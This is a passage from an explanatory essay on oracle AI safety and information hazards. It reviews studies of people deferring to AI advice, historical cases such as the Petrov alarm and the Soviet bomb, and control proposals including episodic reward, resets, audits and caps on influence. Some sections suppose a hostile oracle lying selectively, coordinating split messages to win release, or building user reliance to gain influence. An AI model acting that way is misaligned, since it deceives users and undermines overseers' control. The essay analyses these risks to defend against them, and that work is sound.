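|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Recommendation only | 77% | 23% |

The bare recommendation made a difference of 54 percentage points and the argued one 43, though the gap between them could be chance. The results were much the same when the advice came from an unnamed "moral advisor". Krügel and his co-authors suggest that people welcome any advice that helps them out of a painful dilemma. That would explain why those who followed ChatGPT's bare advice rated its moral authority at an average of only 2.29 out of 6.

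This was a hypothetical question on a screen. The advice dated from December 2022, and later versions of ChatGPT no longer took sides on this dilemma. In the team's earlier experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made differed depending on which advice they had read, which means many of them must have underestimated its influence.

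Advice doesn't affect every kind of decision. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as an expert's, including on some questions unrelated to morality. But advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect, and some decisions based on negative emotions didn't change with advice from either source.

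The participants in these studies were not specialists in the decisions they made. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did test specialists, 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each. If the choice is among five ratings, each suggestion carries about 2.3 bits. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had chosen them. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

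| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored alone. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, since the experiment didn't use a real AI product. Still, the radiologists often followed a single number over what they could see in the whole image.

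### Judges who mostly kept to their own view

Results from real courts are very different. Many American judges receive scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A local rule turns the scores into a recommendation, for example on whether to require cash bail.

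*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of these scores in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. The judge released 705 people without cash bail in each group, out of 948 whose scores the judge saw and 943 whose scores the judge did not see.

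The printout influenced some decisions in each direction, but the changes cancelled out in the totals. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations case by case. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. When the formula recommended bail, the printout raised the share of people who got bail from 43% to 52%. When the formula recommended release without bail, the printout raised the share released that way from 85% to 89%.

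The judge had good reason to resist. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printouts did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, requiring bail from more people who would not have offended anyway. Nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done without that requirement, so these comparisons rest on statistical estimates, and they use interim data from the trial.

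Judges resisted even more in a larger trial in Utah. It covered 9,855 first arrests, and judges decided from written files without a hearing, so no lawyer could argue against the score. The figures in *Triage Score* (2026), by Imai, Shin and colleagues, imply that when the formula recommended release without cash bail, judges ordered it in 20% of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and in 28% if they had, demanding bail in the other 72%. When the formula recommended against release without cash bail, seeing the recommendation made almost no difference to their decisions.

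In both trials, the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points, whereas participants in the drone simulation changed their minds in more than half of the disagreements. The measures differ because the court figures include many cases in which the judge would have agreed with the formula anyway. But the Utah judges would also have disagreed with the formula in many cases, and seeing the recommendation left most of those decisions unchanged.

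Neither trial tested a completely bare score. The printout also listed the facts behind the scores, and the judges had a sworn police account of each arrest. They therefore had more reason to trust the score than if they had seen only a number, which makes the small effect more striking in one way, but they also had information they could use to disagree with it.

People also say that they would resist a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on an ethical military decision, many participants doubted that a robot could understand morality. None mentioned following its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. These statements are weaker evidence than the court trials, because most of the people influenced by ChatGPT's advice also thought they had made up their own minds.

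### The missile alarm of 1983

The best-known case of someone refusing to believe a machine happened at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and then reported four more American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was supposed to report any attack to his commanders, but he told them the system was malfunctioning.

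The alarm was false, and a later investigation attributed it to sunlight on high clouds. In a BBC interview 30 years later (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013), Petrov put the odds that night at 50-50. Radar operators had told him that they saw no missiles, and he doubted that the alert could have passed the system's 28 or 29 checks. He also expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles.

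Petrov knew more about the system than most officers would have. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's programs. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that any of them would have raised the alarm in his place. That is only his opinion, but it is a reason not to treat his refusal as typical.

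A report from Petrov would have gone through at least three higher levels of command, and specialists in Soviet nuclear forces doubt that anyone would have launched missiles because of it, so the case doesn't show that a single bit nearly started a nuclear war. However, *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension in which the United States was openly planning to put new missiles in Europe. Commanders might have been readier than usual to believe the worst, but the Soviet system did not rely on one officer to judge one alarm correctly.

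The alarm also carried more than one bit of information. It included the number of missiles, which was one of Petrov's reasons for disbelieving it. A lamp that only turned red would have been easier to believe because it would have given him less to question.

### What makes people comply

Petrov and the judges had evidence of their own, while the people in the drone simulation had only a faint memory of an image. This probably explains much of the difference in how far they followed the machine. In the simulation, people who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, and those who switched had been 49% confident.

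Expertise seems to help for the same reason, because an expert can get more out of the same evidence. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries with and without an AI system that sometimes raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers judged 63% of the scans with false alarms to be unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the alarms. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers may be partly luck. Wrong advice did influence the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) adds that clinicians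 reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

A record of accuracy can create trust quickly. Dratsch and colleagues had their imaginary product make only ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. By the 3/N rule of thumb, ten correct suggestions are compatible with an error rate of up to 30%, and 30% of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists would have needed about 300 correct suggestions in a row to infer an error rate below 1%. Even then, the inference would hold only if the system kept behaving as before, which an adviser with hidden aims might not do.

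The drone experiments suggest that people may follow an adviser that has no track record. The robot described itself as fallible, and participants never found out whether it had been right. Yet in the second experiment they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.85. Those who rated the robot more highly relative to themselves were more likely to switch. Participants seem to have assumed that a machine would be good at this kind of task.

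Trust can also change how sure people feel without changing what they decide. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A doctor who feels surer for this reason may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

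There is less evidence about time pressure, because none of these studies compared people in a hurry with people who had plenty of time. Participants in the drone simulation could take as long as they liked over their first answer, so people can defer to a machine even without a deadline. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress would make people trust a machine more. They suggest having people deliberate before they see its advice, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures to make people think more analytically reduced overtrust. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its view, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed.

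A deadline probably does the most harm when it prevents someone from getting other evidence. According to Russia Matters, Petrov had about ten minutes to decide, which was enough time to hear from the radar operators. With only one minute, he would have had little evidence except the screen and his knowledge of the software.

Accountability can make people more or less likely to follow a recommendation, depending on what they might be blamed for. Petrov told the BBC that if he had passed the alarm on, nobody would have said a word against him. Soviet protocol required him to rely on the computer, so he risked blame by disbelieving it. The law leaves the decision to bail judges, however, and allows them to ignore the score. In Utah they mostly departed from it by demanding bail. This would make sense if they expected more blame for releasing someone who went on to commit a crime than for detaining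 someone who would not have, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

The direction of the advice matters too. In the drone simulation, people who had first identified a target as civilian were less willing to switch than people who had identified an enemy. The robot's advice was therefore more likely to dissuade someone from attacking than to persuade them to attack, though both were common.

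### From random advice to hostile advice

None of these studies tested a superhuman adviser with hostile aims. The robot's answers were random, the experimenters decided in advance which mammogram ratings would be wrong, and the bail formula has no aims.

The results of the first drone experiment allow a rough estimate of how far a robot that lied deliberately could have misled participants with the same single bit. Participants began with the wrong answer in 28% of rounds. A robot that answers at random agrees with them half the time, which barely changes their error rate, and disagrees half the time, which raises it to 46% in those rounds. Random advice therefore leads to wrong answers in about 37% of all rounds.

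If the robot had known every correct answer and always given the wrong one, it would have agreed with everyone who was wrong and contradicted everyone who was right. The published figures imply that people who were right changed their answer about 53% of the time when the robot contradicted them. If they had reacted to this robot in the same way, the error rate would have been about 66%. Some might have become suspicious, because it would have contradicted them in 72% of rounds instead of half.

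This fits the 2^n bound, which for one bit allows at most twice as many errors as random messages cause, or 74% here. But the bound protects these participants very little, because they so readily acted on a message unrelated to the facts. For them, b is at least 37%, far above one in a billion.

A hostile adviser in the real world could also give honest answers until people trusted it, then lie only about questions on which they had no firm view. The experimenters used neither tactic, except that the mammogram study began with ten correct suggestions, so their results may understate the danger. But the results may also overstate it, because participants knew that no missile would be fired and no patient would go untreated. People might look harder for other evidence if lives depended on the answer.

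More capable models don't make these experiments out of date, since the experimenters controlled what the advice was and better wording can't make a one-bit answer more persuasive. But *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 68,000 prompts from 2023 to 2026, found that people increasingly asked language models to make personal judgments and decisions for them. The 52 people who donated their chat histories had done this more than they realised. These data don't show whether people follow the answers, but they suggest that a single recommendation could now settle more decisions.

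The evidence supports the claim that one bit can decide a high-stakes choice if the person choosing is unsure and has little else to go on, but not that one bit usually will. Judges with a file of evidence and a duty to decide for themselves changed only a few decisions in a hundred.

The operators of a superhuman oracle may be more like the people in the drone simulation than like the judges. They would consult it mainly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, so they would have little evidence to weigh against its advice. If it had been right many times before, they would have less reason to doubt it than the radiologists had after ten mammograms.

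## Does a limit on each answer hold over many answers?

An oracle's operators will want to ask it more than one question, and a guarantee about each answer doesn't automatically cover the series. Thirty yes-or-no answers can turn out in 2^30 different ways, so together they carry as much information as one 30-bit answer.

Suppose a vault opens to a code of 30 binary digits, and a thief gets one digit with each answer. A blind guess works about one time in a billion. The first answer improves the chance to one in 537 million, and after 20 answers it is still only one in 1,024. The next ten answers make success certain. Each answer doubles the thief's chance, so a reviewer who looks at the answers one at a time has no reason to stop at any of them.

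With a hostile oracle, the risk depends on whether answers can do harm in combination. Suppose each fixed answer has a one in a billion chance of causing harm, whatever came before it. Thirty yes-or-no questions have 60 possible answers in total, so the total risk is at most 60 in a billion, or about one in 17 million. But if a particular sequence of answers can do harm that no single answer would, the 2^n bound has to count all 2^30 sequences, which is more than a billion. Even if each fixed sequence has only a one in a billion chance of causing harm, the bound on the total risk is then above 1 and rules nothing out.

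Operators could ask only ten yes-or-no questions if they wanted to keep that bound at about one in a million. Switching to a new oracle wouldn't restart the count, because the same people would read both oracles' answers.

### Two safe answers that are dangerous together

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits and use two oracles to get a 10-bit answer. This is dangerous if the operators can't score the first half until they have the second, because neither oracle will have been rewarded when somebody reads the whole message. Both would gain far more from being released than from answering correctly, so each has a reason to supply half of a message that gets them released.

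Their remedy is to check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second for anything. The first oracle then has nothing to gain from what happens later. If only one of the 32 possible halves is correct and the operators discard the rest, the check also leaves the oracle no choice about which half gets through, so the combined message can be dangerous only if the correct answer is dangerous too.

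This works only if the operators can check the first oracle's answer without finding the full answer themselves. Suppose one of 1,024 street lamps is faulty, and the lamps are on 32 circuits of 32 lamps each. The first oracle can name the circuit, and an engineer can confirm the fault is there before the second oracle names the lamp. If the question is instead which of 1,024 drugs cures a disease, the first oracle can narrow the list to 32, but to check that answer the operators would have to test all 32 drugs, which would identify the cure without the second oracle.

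Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a single oracle whose rewards depend on many questions is in much the same position as several oracles with one question each, so they insist on episodic reward. That rule limits how fast operators can ask questions. If an outcome takes a year to appear and operators ask a question every week, 52 episodes are open at once, and a single release could raise the oracle's reward in all of them. To keep each answer separate, operators would have to ask only one question a year.

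Operators can also reset the oracle after every answer so that it remembers nothing. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* claims only that this prevents certain types of long-term plan. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) argues that even an oracle limited to yes-or-no answers and reset after each one might in principle get a dangerous message out, though he finds it unclear whether this could work in practice.

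*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also describes a random audit as a safeguard. The operators ask only questions that they could answer themselves with enough time. After the oracle has answered, they pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and check them thoroughly, so the oracle can't behave well only when it will be checked. If all thousand are correct, the 3/N rule of thumb suggests an error rate of at most 0.3%. But that rate still allows 3,000 false answers in a million, which could be enough for an oracle that lies only on important questions.

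### How advice can build reliance

A series of answers can also change the person who reads them. Oberman represents this with one number, ε, the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. In each round the person does what the message recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The message then changes ε for the next round:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

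Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose someone follows the advice 20% of the time (ε = 20%) and reliance doesn't fade. A message with η = 0.1 adds a tenth of the remaining 80%, so ε rises to 28%. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, ε approaches η/(η + δ), which is two-thirds if δ is 0.05 and 100% if reliance never fades.

Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without help. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

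The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with reliance. In each round the adviser can send the most helpful answer or a message that builds reliance, which costs an amount c of approval now and brings in more later, at a rate of α per unit of ε. If reliance doesn't fade and the relationship has no set end, this investment pays when

γ > c/(αη + c),

where γ is how much the adviser values approval in the next round compared with approval in this one.

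In the worked case, c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. Because γ is above the threshold of 0.91, an adviser in an endless relationship would build reliance. In a session with a fixed end, a reliance-building message in the first round lowers the adviser's payoff by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in each later round, before discounting. The discounted gains total 0.097 over the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, but 0.102 over the 15 later rounds of a 16-round session, which exceeds it. One extra round therefore changes the best policy, though it lets the channel carry only 1.6 more bits.

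At that point the change is tiny. In a 16-round session, the adviser sends one reliance-building message and ends up influencing 1% of the user's behaviour. The same equations give how much larger the effect would be in longer sessions.

| Rounds in the session | Reliance-building messages | Share of behaviour that follows the advice at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
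| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

The adviser stops at 47% because each further message has less of the user's behaviour left to influence. With γ = 0.99, it would continue to 90%. If the cost c were half as large, building reliance would become worthwhile at a session length of seven rounds.

The model assumes that some messages build reliance whether or not the advice is good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports this for people who never learn the right answers. In its four experiments, these people found an AI that had been wrong on every previous trial as persuasive as one that had always been right. People who learned the right answers adjusted their trust. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study of repeated legal decisions in which trust also depended on the system's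 accuracy and the timing of its errors. The model includes neither factor, so it fits best where users rarely find out whether the advice was right.

Some evidence also suggests that flattery builds reliance, but the effect looks small. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI. Participants generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used a flattering AI than among those who used a neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the experiment. The experiment didn't measure whose advice people followed, and three weeks is too short to show whether reliance would keep growing as the model predicts.

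### What a check, a cap and a reset each limit

Oberman uses the model to compare three safeguards. A check at deployment measures how much of the advice the user follows at the start and confirms that no message can change the user's next action by more than that share allows. But a message cannot affect more behaviour than currently follows the advice, so every message passes this test in every round, even while ε is rising. A message can also build reliance while recommending what the user was going to do anyway, so a reviewer looking for changes in behaviour would find none. He proves that a check that ignores the length of the adviser's planning horizon can't guarantee that the user will keep any control.

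A cap on influence holds ε below a fixed level for good. A hospital might require doctors to decide 19 cases out of 20 without seeing the advice, which would cap ε at 5%. If each round is worth at most 1 to the person, a cap of ε̄ limits the value the adviser can take from them to

ε̄/(1 − γ)².

Even a tight cap can allow a large loss. With a 5% cap and γ = 0.9, the loss can be as much as 5 out of a possible 10.

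The cap doesn't undo past harm. Suppose one step would ruin a person permanently, and the adviser recommends it in every round. A person who follows the advice 5% of the time has a 40% chance of ruin within 10 rounds and a 92% chance within 50. The formula still holds, but only because it gives little weight to late losses. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the permitted level, and the people who enforce caps may rely on AI advice themselves.

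In the worked case, resetting the memory every 15 rounds removes the adviser's reason to build reliance, because the relationship ends before the effort becomes worthwhile. But the reset doesn't limit how much influence the adviser could gain within a session if it had another reason to try. With messages ten times as effective (η = 0.1), ε could go from zero to 77% in 15 rounds, and a user who trusted the adviser from the start would begin with a higher ε.

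The model also assumes that a reset returns the user's reliance to its starting level. In practice, deleting an oracle's memory leaves its users' habits in place. This matters less if the oracle's objective really covers only the current session, since it then gains nothing from lasting habits. The protection therefore depends on the same assumption as Armstrong and O'Rourke's episodic reward. Neither a cap nor a reset prevents people's skills from fading through disuse, and both reduce the benefits of advice.

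### When the adviser has fewer messages

None of these safeguards limits the number of messages. Oberman assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the user could do, including carrying on as before. The adviser then never becomes less powerful when the user relies on it more, because it can always tell a compliant user to do what they would have done anyway. Oberman considers this assumption realistic for language models, whose messages can be almost any text.

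An example in his supplement shows what can change when the assumption fails. A user chooses between actions A and B. The oracle does better if the user picks A, because it earns approval when A goes well. If the oracle can say "do A" or "do B", a more compliant user never leaves it worse off. If its designers remove "do A", it can only recommend B. It would then do better with a user who ignored it, so it would have no reason to build reliance.

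So a shorter list of messages can remove the incentive that the check at deployment misses, but only if the right message is removed. If the oracle's objective had favored B, removing "do A" would not have hindered it, and designers who don't know an oracle's objective can't tell which message to remove.

### One bias across many users

Oberman notes that his guarantees cover a single relationship, not a whole society. An oracle with many users could have a large effect even if it influenced each of them only slightly, because a bias shared by all its answers adds up, while independent errors tend to cancel out.

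Suppose 10 million people each ask an oracle which of two equally good banks to use, and all of them follow its one-bit answer. If the oracle picked at random for each person, the difference between the banks would typically be about 3,000 customers. If it named the first bank 51% of the time, that bank would get about 200,000 more customers than the other. Even if only one person in ten followed the advice and the rest split evenly, the difference would be about 20,000.

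Identical advice can also be dangerous even if it is unbiased. If an oracle tells one small investor to sell a share, the price hardly moves, but if it tells a million investors on the same morning, the price may collapse. Operators who estimated the risk from how one investor would react would therefore greatly underestimate it. Resetting the oracle between users wouldn't help, because copies of the same system tend to give the same advice even without memory or communication.

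A customer who asks the oracle about banks once can't detect a 51% bias. A regulator with a record of 10,000 answers would have a reasonable chance of detecting it, since the bias would then be about twice the typical random error. The regulator can do this only because the banks are equally good, so an unbiased oracle is known to name each one half the time. For most questions people would ask an oracle, such as which treatment to choose or which applicant to hire, nobody knows what the unbiased split would be.

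## How much is given away by revealing that something is possible?

A one-bit answer can affect people who never consult the oracle. Suppose its operators ask whether a new kind of engine would work, and engineers elsewhere learn that the answer was "yes". The answer contains no instructions, but those engineers now have a reason to think that working on such an engine would be worthwhile, and some of them may start building one.

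### Why "it works" can be worth so much

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, so it breaks even at a 10% chance of success. A laboratory that puts its chance at 5% expects to get back 5, so it doesn't start. At 50% it expects to get back 50, so it starts.

A single "yes" to the question of whether something is possible can raise a laboratory's estimated chance of achieving it from 5% to 50%. That estimate is the chance that the thing is possible multiplied by the chance that the laboratory would succeed if it is. If those are 10% and 50%, the product is 5%. Proof that somebody else has done it raises the first number to 100% and leaves the second unchanged.

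| Laboratory's chance if the thing is possible | Expected profit while possibility is 10% likely | Expected profit once possibility is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | −9.2 | −2 |
| 50% | −5 | 40 |
| 90% | −1 | 80 |

None of the three laboratories would start before the news. Afterwards the two stronger ones would, but the weakest still wouldn't. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from zero to 95%. The factor of 2^n doesn't describe a change that starts from zero, as with the thief whom a tip persuaded to risk a fine.

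An oracle's "yes" is weaker evidence than a working engine because the oracle may be mistaken or lying. A hostile oracle could say "yes" to make people waste money, or "no" to keep them out of a promising field. The best historical evidence of how much people learn from finding out that something is possible comes from a public demonstration, which leaves much less doubt than an oracle's answer.

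### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Three of the forms of information he distinguishes matter most here. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The idea alone may be enough for a well-prepared developer, and Bostrom adds that just demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes others more likely to copy it. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and a hint about where to look can shorten that search.

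A cap on output works best against data hazards, such as blueprints, because they are long. It does much less against idea hazards and attention hazards, since an idea can be short and a few bits can direct people to a text they already have.

Refusing to answer can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. So an oracle that answers every question about engines except one gives its users reason to suspect that the withheld answer is valuable.

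Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes some dangerous messages, such as a dictator's order to invade a country, which does its harm as a command rather than as knowledge. His paper catalogues hazards but doesn't try to estimate how common or serious each one is, which requires looking at cases.

### Farm Hall, August 1945

In the summer of 1945 the Allies held ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, covers the evening of 6 August, when the physicists heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, who had directed the German uranium project, said he didn't believe a word of it. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, had thought such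 a bomb was another twenty years away.

The official announcement at nine o'clock convinced the German physicists that the Allies had built an atomic bomb. Within minutes they were guessing how the Allies had prepared the uranium, and judging the guesses by the size of the workforce, which Heisenberg gave as 180,000. They therefore had more information than the single bit that a bomb was possible. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had recognized at dinner, while he still doubted the news, that such news could help others do the same. If the job was easy and the Allies knew it, he said, then "they know that we will soon find out how to do it".

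That evening Heisenberg gave Hahn a rough estimate which implied that a bomb needed tons of uranium. On 14 August, in a lecture to the other internees, he used a different method and arrived at a far smaller amount.

How much of this was due to the news depends on what Heisenberg had understood before. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose held that he had misconceived the problem throughout the war. If so, the news led him to correct a years-old error in eight days. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, reject this. They find the necessary pieces scattered through a report he wrote for the German army in 1939–40, and they think the estimate he gave Hahn, a chemist, was only a simple illustration. On their account, the news did little more than prompt him to put together what he already had. Klaus Gottstein similarly holds that Heisenberg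 thought a bomb possible in principle but impracticable during the war, and had refrained from calculating precisely how much uranium it would need.

According to all of these accounts, Heisenberg had nearly everything he needed before he heard the news. Press coverage may have given him further clues during the week. The official American history came out on 12 August, but the first printing was only about 1,000 copies, so a copy is unlikely to have reached him in time.

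The clearest change was in the physicists' judgment of how much time and how many resources a bomb would take. In June 1942 they had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that building one with the resources they had would take at least three to five years. About a year before Hiroshima, an official asked Heisenberg whether the Americans might drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and he answered "no" with complete conviction.

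An earlier "yes" would not necessarily have given Germany a bomb. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that in 1942 he and his colleagues wouldn't have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men. Some of the others doubted that they could have built a bomb at all, or expected that the Allies would have bombed the factories. These men had reasons to make excuses, and when Weizsäcker claimed that they had failed because they hadn't wanted to succeed, Hahn said he didn't believe it. Farm Hall is good evidence that a demonstration can make experts rethink a problem very fast, but it can't show what these men would have built, because they were prisoners.

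### Flerov and the missing papers

While serving in the air force after the German invasion of 1941, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov tried to keep up with foreign research on uranium and found that articles had stopped appearing. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he inferred that the work had become secret and that other countries were trying to make an atomic bomb. He wrote to leading scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942, and eventually to Stalin.

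Flerov learned something from the American and British physicists' silence because he knew how much they used to publish. A reader who had never followed the subject would have learned nothing from it.

It is harder to say how much the letters achieved. Stalin approved a uranium project on 28 September 1942. Sergei Kaftanov, who was in charge of science for the wartime government, later recalled that the letters were one of the essential reasons, but this is one participant's memory. Distorted versions of the letters have also been published, according to a 2000 paper by the weapons physicist German Goncharov.

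The Soviet Union also had information from spies. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that a secret British report reached Moscow in October 1941, concluding that a bomb was possible and could be ready in two or three years. Nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Holloway links the 1942 decision to other intelligence, which concerned German work on a bomb, and his account of it doesn't mention Flerov's letters. The letters may have helped, but the evidence doesn't support the popular story that one man's inference started the Soviet project.

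Soviet scientists changed their minds about the feasibility of an atomic bomb when they saw the intelligence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that people had assumed such a weapon was out of reach for the foreseeable future until the secret reports suggested otherwise. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist Stalin's government put in charge of the bomb project, read the British report in late 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

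### What Hiroshima added for Stalin

Even then the project stayed small. In a September 1944 letter, held in the Wilson Center's digital archive, Kurchatov was still pleading with Beria for more support. In May 1945 the two of them asked for about 400 more people for his laboratory.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee to run the Soviet atomic bomb project. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the project's shift to a high-priority industrial effort from that point. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, most of them in mining and construction.

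Soviet spending on a bomb after Hiroshima resembles the worked example, in which a rival pays for something after seeing that it works, but Stalin already had good evidence that a bomb would work. His agents had reported that the Americans were about to test a plutonium bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had supplied a detailed description of it. Hiroshima made this evidence impossible to dismiss as a trick, which mattered in a government as suspicious as Stalin's. It also raised the value of having a bomb, because a rival now had one, had used it, and might use it to dictate the terms of peace. In the worked example, that would be like raising the 100 as well as the 5%. The timing of the spending isn't enough to separate the two effects.

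In 1941, a detailed report by expert physicists produced no action for months, whereas a later public event that carried far less technical information made the project the state's first priority. The number of bits in each would have been a very poor guide to its effect.

Espionage probably affected when the Soviet Union got the bomb more than whether it got one. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design because Kurchatov and his chief designer were under pressure to finish quickly. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that once the bomb's existence became known, the Soviet Union was bound to get it eventually, with or without spies. The Moscow Times reported that even Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior Russian intelligence official, conceded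 that the stolen material would have been useless if Soviet science hadn't already been close.

### The Smyth report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published a book about how it had made the bomb (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). The book is known as the Smyth report, after the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted it to mark the limit of what people could say in public about the bomb.

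Groves withheld technical details but released the outline, including which ways of producing bomb material had worked. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he thought anyone could piece the outline together from newspapers. Critics at the time thought the outline was the more dangerous part to release, because it could guide others, who would then work out the details themselves. In Bostrom's terms, Groves guarded against data hazards, while his critics worried about idea hazards.

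A small calculation illustrates the critics' point. Suppose there are ten equally promising routes to a goal, only one works, and each costs 10 units to try. A group that tries them in random order will spend 55 units on average before it succeeds. Telling the group which route works takes only three or four bits and reduces its spending to 10 units. The group still has to do all the work on that route, and Groves's missing details would have helped with that.

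Soviet readers took the report seriously. A Russian edition came out in Moscow in 1946, from a railway publisher according to LinguaHiroshima's catalogue. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that the Russian edition contained a sentence the Americans had cut from their second edition, about an unforeseen problem that had nearly stopped their reactors from working. He took this as a sign that Soviet experts had compared the editions closely. If he was right, the cut drew attention to what it was meant to hide. However, a reader of the blog later found the same sentence in the British edition of 1945, so the translators may have used that edition instead.

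The Soviet designers probably learned little from the report, since they already had intelligence from Fuchs. It may have been more useful to people lower in the project. Kurchatov couldn't reveal where his best information came from, and many of his scientists never saw the intelligence, but anyone could read a published book.

The report even reached the prison camps. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn describes reading it over two nights in a camp and later explaining it from memory to a group of prisoners in Moscow. One of them was the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, an expert on the biological effects of radiation. He had been in prison for a year and knew nothing about the bomb, but he could fill in parts that Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or misunderstood. Historians treat the book with caution, but if the story is true, it shows how much a listener with relevant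 expertise can add to an incomplete message.

### Reasoning models, proofs and software flaws

AI laboratories follow each other's announcements closely, and copying a result takes months. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company published charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time spent reasoning. It hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish the details of its training method.

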